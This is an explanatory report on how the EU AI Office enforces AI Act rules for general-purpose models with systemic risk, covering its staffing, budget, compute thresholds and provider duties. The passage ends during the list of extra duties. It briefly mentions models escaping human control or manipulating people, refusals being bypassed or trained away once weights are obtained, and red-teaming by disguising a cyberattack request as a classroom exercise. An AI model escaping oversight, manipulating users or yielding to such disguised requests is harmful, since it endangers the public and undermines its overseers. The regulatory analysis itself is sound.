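# The EU AI Office as enforcer of the rules on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk

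## What the AI Office is and which law it enforces

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, that supervises companies offering general-purpose AI models on the EU market, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The rules it enforces are in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as carrying systemic risk, have extra duties. Because the Act is a regulation, it binds companies directly in all 27 member states without national parliaments having to pass their own laws.

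Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has had formal powers over any company that offers an advanced model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a bulletin of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office may request information and documents, obtain access to the model in order to evaluate it, and require the company to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In serious cases it may request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI).

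### Models, systems and systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, and who supervises a product often depends on the difference. A model is a very large set of numbers, fitted to data, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as a paragraph of text. A system is something a person can use. According to the Act's preamble, quoted in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. For example, GPT-4 is a model, while ChatGPT, with its chat window and accounts, is a system. One model can be part of thousands of systems, most of them built by companies other than the one that trained it.

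The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream systems or applications. A model that only reads chest X-rays does not qualify, however accurate it is. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, which can include releasing it for free. The duties fall on the "provider", the person or company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

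Systemic risk is the harder term. In banking it means the danger that one failure drags down other institutions. The AI Act keeps the idea of spread and ties it to the abilities of the most advanced models. A risk counts as systemic if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that equal or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
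- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model into the products that other companies make with it.

The first condition makes the concept relative, because it compares a model with the most advanced models of the day, and that standard rises whenever a laboratory releases a stronger one. The Act also sets a threshold of training computation above which it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), gives examples that include models that help someone carry out a cyberattack or cause a chemical, biological or nuclear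 disaster, models that escape human control, and models that manipulate people or endanger their fundamental rights.

Systemic risk is different from "high risk", a label the AI Act gives to systems based on what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates a borrower's credit as examples. Even a system built on a modest model can be high-risk. A model's systemic-risk status depends on what the model is able to do, so it keeps that status even if every product that contains it is harmless.

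### The institutions involved

The Commission is led by 27 commissioners, one from each member state, who decide collectively and are known together as the College. Below them, the permanent staff work in departments called directorates-general, which are roughly equivalent to ministries. The AI Office belongs to the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), where the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it. "Communications" here refers to telecommunications networks and, more broadly, to digital policy, not to press relations. TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?* describes DG CONNECT as the department in charge of digital technology.

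The AI Office has no legal personality. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and provides that every reference to the AI Office in the Act is to be read as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore legally holds the power to fine companies, even when the press attributes that power to the AI Office.

The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and the Council, made up of national government ministers, adopted the Act on a proposal from the Commission. European Sources Online dates the Parliament's approval to 13 March 2024 and the Council's to 21 May. The two institutions can also amend the Act, and did so in July 2026 with a law known as the AI Omnibus. The Commission can adjust a few parts by itself, including the computation threshold. Neither the Parliament nor the Council decides whether a particular company has broken the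 rules.

The AI Board, through which the member states take part at EU level, does not enforce these rules either. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page describes it as a key advisory body with representatives from each member state that coordinates the national authorities, shares technical and regulatory expertise and advises on AI policy.

The most relevant national authorities here are the market surveillance authorities. Their name comes from product safety law, where bodies of this kind check that goods on sale, such as toys or machinery, meet EU requirements. The AI Act extends this arrangement to AI systems.

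### Who supervises what

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. A national authority cannot open its own case against a model's provider under that chapter, but it can request that the Commission use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks.

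Central enforcement is practical because a provider typically offers the same model throughout the EU. If 27 national authorities tested it separately, they would each need the same scarce expertise and might reach 27 different conclusions. The drawback is that a single institution decides whether the rules are enforced at all.

Unlike models, AI systems are supervised by national authorities by default, but the exceptions have become considerable. Under Article 75 as amended by the AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises two groups of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or another company in its corporate group. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, a category that comes from the EU's Digital Services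 Act.

The first group has its own exceptions, which return some systems to the national level. These exceptions cover AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, and AI in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also cover certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

An invented example may make this easier to follow. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it.

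| What is under supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| The model | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| The company's own chatbot, which runs on the model | The AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that an unrelated German firm builds on the model | The German market surveillance authority |
| The company's own AI component for a surgical robot | A national authority, because medical devices have their own EU legislation |

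If the recruitment tool treats applicants unfairly, the German authority deals with the German firm, but it has to go to the AI Office if it suspects that the model is the cause. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a *system* that the office supervises, the amended Act gives the office four months to say whether it will act. Article 88 sets no such deadline for requests about models.

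The office's powers also depend on whether it is supervising AI systems or models. It has the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems, plus those added by the Omnibus. The Commission relies on a separate set of articles for models. The law firm CMS observes that these articles allow the Commission to take "the necessary actions" and do not limit it to the measures in the EU's general market surveillance law.

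On the national side, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, though the deadline was 2 August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. More states may have done so since. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over models, but it meant that, at least in the spring, much of the supervision of systems existed mainly on paper. In its August announcement, the Commission conceded that effective enforcement would also depend on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them adequate resources.

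### The timetable

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates, several of which the Omnibus has since changed. The table uses the dates in the amended text.

| Date | What it switched on, or will |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force; the main duties did not yet apply |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first bans on harmful AI practices, and rules on AI literacy |
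| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models; rules on governance |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers; duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
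| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems, in two stages |

For a year, model providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. The gap was deliberate. Under Article 113, Chapter V applied from 2 August 2025, but the article on fines was expressly delayed, and the Commission's investigative powers began only on the Act's general start date a year later.

In the interval, the office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, informal exchanges with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the relevant providers had also signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet their duties. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice". It expects them to continue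 and perhaps intensify, with its formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The change in August 2026 therefore affected what a provider risks by refusing to cooperate more than it affected the office's daily routine. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, as saying beforehand that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory".

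Providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline is in the third paragraph of Article 111, which deals with products that were already on the market when the rules arrived. The Omnibus replaced the article's second paragraph, on high-risk systems, and added a fourth, on the marking of AI-generated content, but left the third unchanged. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the deadline.

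As of early December 2026, the provider of a model that first reached the EU market in spring 2025 has almost eight months left to comply. If the same company released another model in autumn 2025, its duties for that model applied from the day of release, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The transition period covers only older models, so it matters less as companies replace them. WSGR Data Advisor advises providers to determine which date applies to each model and to document why.

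## The office's place in the Commission, its staff and who signs its decisions

The powers that took effect in August 2026 belong to the Commission as a whole, so their use depends on who inside it prepares a case, who signs the decision, and how many staff are available.

### Legal form

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, signed by Thierry Breton, then commissioner for the internal market. The decision took effect on 21 February, more than five months before the AI Act entered into force. The Parliament and the Council had reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023 but had not yet adopted it, so the decision refers throughout to a "forthcoming Regulation", and its preamble allows for a revision once the Act is in place.

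Article 1 of the decision makes the office "part of the administrative structure" of DG CONNECT. The preamble adds that the office is subject to the directorate-general's annual management plan and must follow the Commission's internal processes. None of the nine articles creates a management board, gives the director a fixed term or shields the staff from instructions. A footnote specifies that, despite its name, the AI Office is not a "European Office", the term in EU budget law for a Commission body with its own budget rules, such as the one that runs recruitment competitions for EU staff.

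Unlike the AI Office, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has legal personality and a management board on which the member states sit. OLAF, the anti-fraud office, is part of the Commission like the AI Office, but EU legislation forbids its director-general to take instructions on investigations from anyone, including the Commission. The AI Act contains no such clause for the AI Office, which is why some critics want a separate authority.

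Because the office is not a separate legal body, a provider that wants to contest a fine has to sue the Commission. The Commission can also reorganise the office by amending its own decision, without asking the Parliament or the Council. But it could not stop supervising general-purpose models, because Article 88 of the Act assigns it that task.

### From the case team to the College

In the 2024 decision the Commission gave the office the task of investigating possible infringements and of "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". The office prepares, in other words, and someone higher up decides. For a decision as serious as a fine, the route follows the Commission's ordinary hierarchy:

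1. A case team gathers the evidence and writes a draft. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a hiring notice from July, describes teams in which technology specialists and lawyers investigate together while paralegals keep the files and track the deadlines. For a model with systemic risk, the technical members would come mainly from the AI Safety unit.
2. The heads of the units involved approve the draft and send it to Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office.
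3. Sioli submits it to Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CONNECT. The directorate-general consults the Commission's Legal Service and any other department with a stake in the case.
4. Viola sends the file to Executive Vice-President Virkkunen, whose political advisers review it.
5. Virkkunen proposes the decision to the College. The commissioners can adopt it at a meeting, by simple majority if they vote, or by written procedure, in which a draft passes if no commissioner objects before a deadline.

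Not every letter needs the approval of the full College. Under the Commission's rules of procedure, the College may empower one commissioner to take management and administrative measures in its name, and that commissioner can usually delegate the power to a director-general. The decision of January 2024 doesn't grant this power, and could hardly have done so, because the Act's powers did not yet exist. The limits on what the College may delegate come from competition law, under which the Commission has investigated and fined companies for decades.

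Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice mark those limits. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Court accepted that a single commissioner could order an inspection of a company, because an inspection only prepares a case and counts as a measure of management. In *Commission v BASF* (1994), it held that the College itself must adopt both the result and the reasoning of a decision finding that companies have broken the competition rules. The commissioners share responsibility for such a decision, so each must be able to take part in it.

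If the courts treat the AI Act in the same way, the College can delegate requests for information and probably also requests for access to a model, since both only prepare a case. It can also delegate preliminary findings, because they do not decide the case. The College must decide on fines itself. Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model are harder to classify because competition law has no close equivalent, but an order that takes a major product off the EU market is difficult to describe as routine management. So is a decision that makes a provider's commitments binding and closes the case. This division is an inference from the case law, and the College could delegate less than the courts would allow.

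According to Mätzler, the office titled its first formal requests "Simple request for information". In competition law, a simple request is a letter that the Commission's staff can send without a formal decision, so officials well below the College probably signed these letters.

Officials can probably open an investigation and conduct much of it on their own initiative, but they cannot impose a fine. The commissioners vote on that, and the vote of a commissioner responsible for trade or industry counts as much as Virkkunen's.

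### The units and the people who run them

The AI Office is one directorate of DG CONNECT, and its page on the European Commission's website lists six units and two advisers. Most enforcement work falls to Regulation and Compliance (unit A.2) and AI Safety (unit A.3), and the July hiring notice is mainly for posts in those two.

The AI Safety unit is the most important one for models with systemic risk, but it had no permanent head for a year and a half. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the post had been vacant since the office was set up in June 2024. Delescluse took the post in December 2025 with two decades of experience in digital policy.

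Kilian Gross headed Regulation and Compliance from the start. He had coordinated AI policy at DG CONNECT, and later also became the office's deputy director. In November 2025, MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025) reported that he would run a different directorate in the same department, from a date not yet fixed. The office was therefore due to lose an official who had played a key role in the AI Act, at about the time it gained a head of safety.

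The other four units fund research, coordinate policy and encourage the use of AI:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics has Cécile Huet as its head, according to the staff directory EU Matrix.
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination is under Malgorzata Nikowska, whom The Parliament Magazine's *Malgorzata Nikowska*, a speaker profile for an event in February 2026, describes as head of unit.
- AI for Societal Good went to Martin Bailey when the office opened, as Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported.
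- AI in Health and Life Science is a later addition. Euronews (2024) counted only five departments when the Commission presented the office in May 2024.

Sioli has led the office since then. She has been an EU official since 1997 and was previously the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, so her appointment provided some continuity. Euronews described the office as a restructuring of an existing AI unit. AI Week's conference profile, *Lucilla Sioli*, lists her responsibilities as overseeing the implementation of the AI Act, promoting trustworthy AI and international cooperation. Viola was still director-general on 1 October 2026, when Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Tlc* quoted him on fibre networks, another part of his department's work.

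The lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control at Oxford. His field uses mathematics to establish whether a system that behaves partly at random, such as an autonomous vehicle, will stay within set limits. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his role as supporting the scientific assessment of general-purpose models, along with testing, evaluation and innovation. The Commission's job advertisement, quoted by Euronews (2025), was for someone to "lead the scientific approach" to these models in close collaboration with the safety unit. On the office's organisation chart, the adviser sits beside the units and does not run one, so Abate's influence will depend on whether Delescluse, Sioli and the people above them take his advice.

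### Enforcement and promotion under one director

The four units that do not enforce the Act work on the office's second mandate, which it has had from the beginning. In the 2024 decision, the European Commission instructed the office to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" and to contribute to the EU's competitiveness and economic growth. The office now helps carry out the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which aims to get more European businesses to use AI, and GenAI4EU, a programme for new uses of generative AI in industry and the public sector.

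The department above the office has the same combination of roles. According to the European Commission's *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*, the department's job is to "support, fund and regulate" digital technologies, and it wants Europe to become a leading continent in AI innovation.

This arrangement has some merit, because staff who work with developers every day learn how the industry operates, and a regulator that knows nothing about its market tends to write bad orders. But Sioli, Viola and Virkkunen are each responsible for both mandates, and the decision has no rule on which takes priority when they conflict. Suppose the safety unit proposed to restrict a model on which thousands of European firms had just built products with the office's encouragement. The people weighing that proposal would also be responsible for the adoption targets. The safety unit could cite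 the word "trustworthy" in the decision to support its case, but that word does not give it a veto.

### How many people work there

In May 2024 the Commission planned for the office to have 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80 of them, according to Euronews. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, put the number at more than 125, with another 35 due by the end of that year, which would have brought the total to about 160. In mid-2026 Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament (MEP), in a written reply that the office had more than 140 staff. It had reached its original target after two years but had apparently fallen short of the more recent one. The office's web page still gave the figure of 125 after May 2026, so that number is out of date.

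Müller asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them. According to the answer quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity".

Shortly afterwards, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), an article in The Next Web from 28 July, gave a lower figure of 36 staff for the "evaluation unit". The office has no unit of that name, but evaluating models is the safety unit's job, so the two figures very probably describe the same group. The gap could come from a different date or from leaving out support staff, though neither source explains it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report from late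 September that gave the safety unit about 40 people, which supports the higher figure.

For most purposes, the difference between 36 and just over 40 matters less than what all these figures leave out. They exclude the lawyers in Regulation and Compliance, who also work on enforcement, and they do not show how many people can run a demanding test on a frontier model. Someone with a technical background in network security, for example, may not know how to measure whether a model would help to make a pathogen.

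The office can get help from outside its own staff. The 2024 decision requires it to work with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a Commission research centre, on testing models. ENISA supports DG CONNECT on cybersecurity, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model, as Pisonero Hernández reports. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. The office's staff still have to decide what to test and whether the results are good enough to base a decision on.

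### Why hiring has been slow

Complaints about recruitment began before the office formally opened. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* described an office without a leader or enough staff two months after the Parliament approved the Act, when the Commission had already identified 64 things for it to deliver. The most senior scientific post, lead scientific adviser, took longer to fill than any other. Applications closed in December 2024, but the job was vacant in May 2025 and still vacant in December 2025, when Bertuzzi noted the gap. Abate was appointed only around the start of enforcement, so the office had no lead scientist throughout the drafting of the Code of Practice.

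Pay is the most obvious cause. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, told the publication that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn seven figures. No public body will match that, and the Commission has less room than most because its pay scales are rigid. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can pay its specialists more than ordinary civil servants earn.

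The hiring procedure is a separate problem, and one the Commission could do more about. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. (The institute also funds Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.) The July 2026 notice supports his claim that hiring is slow. Applicants had until 8 September to express interest and also had to register in a separate EU database. The Commission may then give them multiple-choice tests, interviews or both, for posts it expects to fill during 2027. Passing the tests does not guarantee an offer.

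The contracts are also short. They last one year at first and can be extended to a maximum of six. A researcher with a permanent position elsewhere might reasonably hesitate to take one, and those who do have to leave around when they know the most about the companies they supervise.

Recruitment is limited to EU citizens with a working knowledge of a second EU language. There is also pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he did not think this was a "hard-coded requirement" and attributed it to an implicit political wish. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface pointed to a shortage that faster procedures would not fix: there are few European specialists, and many of them prefer London, Paris or the United States to Brussels.

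The citizenship rule probably hurts recruitment more than the informal balancing does. The UK institute, which can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It was founded only a year before the AI Office and has no law like the AI Act to enforce.

Still, the safety unit has attracted people whom the UK institute or an AI laboratory would have wanted to hire. Its first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. At least two members of the office left for such organisations in 2025.

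### The budget and the size it would need

Unlike an agency, the office has no budget of its own. Under Article 8 of the 2024 decision, its permanent officials come from DG CONNECT's existing workforce. The Commission pays for contract staff from the administrative funds of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme for digital technology, and covers the office's operating costs from that programme's section on AI. It therefore pays for testing models out of a fund whose main purpose is to spread the use of AI.

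Transformer, citing the Center for Future Generations, puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million the UK institute started with. The comparison is rough because the UK figure is a starting sum and four of the AI Office's units do no model testing.

The European Commission expects to hire about 40 contract agents in 2027, all of them to strengthen enforcement. The specialisms it wants include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which closely match the Commission's own examples of systemic risk. The plan depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right in its notice to postpone or stop the recruitment.

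Two estimates suggest that 40 staff would not be enough. Christoph (2026) reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, because the staff and budget now planned look inadequate for the enforcement work to come. Axel Voss, a German MEP, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units together needed at least 200.

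Even if all 40 recruits joined the safety unit and nobody left, it would have just over 80 people, about half of Pour Demain's figure. Counting the lawyers in the compliance unit would close part of the gap. The figures of 160 and 200 are judgements about how much supervision is desirable, not calculations based on the number of models, tests or cases. A sceptic could argue that a few dozen excellent evaluators with full access to a model would achieve more than 160 people reading compliance documents.

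Christoph's comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a stronger argument than the headcount. The Commission opened its first formal case under that law, against X, within months of the main duties taking effect. The team behind the case was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition enforcement, which the AI Office lacks. The independent evaluators the Office might turn to are also scarce.

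### What the AI Omnibus added

While the office was still recruiting for its original tasks, the Omnibus also made it responsible for supervising most AI systems that companies build on their own models, as well as AI within very large online platforms and search engines. In May, before the law was formally adopted, Christoph warned that these added tasks would "compound the resourcing challenge".

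He was right to worry, because there is more of the new work and it is of a different kind. Model supervision concerns a limited number of companies, and 27 had signed the Code of Practice by mid-September 2025. But each may sell several products built on its model, and a large platform can run many AI systems at once, from chat assistants to image generators. Checking whether a chatbot tells users that they are talking to a machine also takes different skills from testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

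The workload will grow in stages, and the heaviest part, the rules for high-risk systems, starts only in December 2027. The 40 new contract agents should have arrived by then, if the budget allows, but the Commission is hiring them to enforce the whole AI Act, so they will have to divide their time between models and systems.

When staff are short, managers will tend to assign them to work on AI systems rather than models, because the four-month deadline for answering national authorities covers only requests about systems.

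The Omnibus also saves some effort. A fault in a chatbot often comes from the underlying model, and an office that supervises both can trace the fault without first asking another authority for the file. The company also doesn't have to explain the same product to several national regulators.

Two enforcement teams in the Commission now oversee ChatGPT. It falls under the AI Office because OpenAI built it on its own models, and under a second team because the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Uuk summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface, who sees the main remaining gap in the institutions rather than in the two laws. She recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared method for rating risks.

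## Which models face the systemic-risk rules and what their providers must do

A safety unit of about 40 people can supervise the most advanced models only if there are few of them, and the AI Act's classification rules determine how many qualify. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Models that meet the first condition are classified automatically.

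### The compute threshold

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one basic calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

A lower threshold for training compute helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at more than 10^23 FLOP for models that generate text or speech, or that turn text into images or video. This threshold is only indicative. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, even at 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

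For many large language models, the guidelines offer a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 stands for the work per parameter and token: roughly two operations to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. For a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

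6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is below the threshold, and the model would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach it. A model of 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens is well above it:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Providers can also estimate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would pass 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks. Whichever method a provider chooses, the Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent.

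The compute total is cumulative, so it includes fine-tuning as well as the first large training run. If a company generates private synthetic data and keeps only the best tenth, it must count the compute used to generate all the data, including what it discarded. The company can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training.

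The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. The Commission therefore accepts, in its answers to companies, that the transition period for older models may still cover "a 'release' happening now". Outsiders often can't tell whether a new version qualifies, because companies rarely disclose which training run it comes from.

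### Where compute is a poor guide

The Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Its main advantage is that a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is not yet a model to test for capabilities.

Capable models can fall below the threshold. One cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The guidelines let the developer leave out the compute that went into the large model, so the small one can gain much of its ability and still stay below the threshold. The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses after release, though many recent models do better on hard problems when they have more time to reason.

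A model's design also affects how much compute its training takes. The guidelines recommend the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters, the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. Counting only the active ones, which is closer to the work done, it gives 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. Yet the model competed with leading American models of its day on many benchmarks, and lawyers at Pinsent Masons were among those who asked what DeepSeek meant for the EU's rule.

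As the most advanced models improve, the threshold also becomes more likely to cover models that lack high-impact capabilities. These capabilities are by definition those of the most advanced models, but the threshold is fixed at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. A model trained with slightly more compute than that would have been near the frontier when the legislators chose the figure, but is probably well behind it in late 2026.

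*Training compute thresholds*, a collection of external studies on the AI Act, describes problems with estimating training compute for complex designs and verifying companies' figures, and calls for standardised methods.

The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can do so by delegated act, without a new law. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the AI Omnibus changes, still sets it at 10^25. The July 2025 guidelines also appear to be unchanged. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* still presents them as the Commission's interpretation.

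Keeping the old threshold is defensible as long as the Commission uses its other powers to correct it. The Commission can exempt a large but unremarkable model from the systemic-risk rules and designate a small one that is dangerous. Both take staff time, and the second requires the AI Office to notice the model first.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the status

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips long in advance, the Commission's guidelines call for them to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify then if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The office can therefore learn of a frontier model months before the public does. The notification must state the estimated compute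 to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it.

A company that plans a smaller model must keep monitoring its compute, because later training can push the total over the line.

When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks, but it bears the burden of proof. The most natural argument is that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission wants benchmark results to support this, or forecasts if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design, its training data and the tools it is expected to use. How far the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold matters too, so a provider has a better chance with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than with one at 10^26.

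A provider cannot use safeguards to argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission regards training a model to refuse questions about pathogens, for example, as managing the risk, not removing it. This is sensible, since users sometimes get around such refusals, and anyone who obtains the model's parameters can often train the refusals away.

Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. The extra duties apply in the meantime, so a provider cannot postpone its safety work by objecting. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially.

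### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It has had this power since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines. It can use it to cover models whose providers should have notified it and didn't, as well as models below the threshold that are as capable or influential as those above it.

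For models below the threshold, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first few (reproduced in *Annex XIII* by the compliance firm Prighter) concern size: the number of parameters, the quality or amount of data, and the compute, which can be estimated from cost, training time or energy use. The others (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) are more useful for finding models that the threshold misses. They include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and unusual inputs and outputs such as biological sequences.

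The Act also considers a model's reach, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. That alone doesn't make the risk systemic, because the Commission still has to assess the criteria as a whole. But a model with modest capabilities could qualify if it were very widely used, which is in tension with a definition of systemic risk that starts from exceptional capabilities. A provider whose model was designated on this basis would have a good argument to put to the Court of Justice.

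A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed, but only for new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives no count of providers, referring only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". A public list matters because several leading developers no longer disclose their models' parameter or token counts, so outsiders cannot calculate the models' training compute.

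### What every provider owes

All providers of general-purpose models have the duties in the European Commission's *Article 53*, whether or not their models carry systemic risk. They must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how they trained and tested it, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
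- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of having their works mined for data;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The Commission does not count a licence as open-source if it bans commercial use or requires extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

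A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. Under the guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model above, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning requires. A company that exceeded this threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model would also take on the systemic-risk duties.

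### The extra duties for systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines summarises.

The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm, for example by disguising a request for help with a cyberattack as a classroom exercise.

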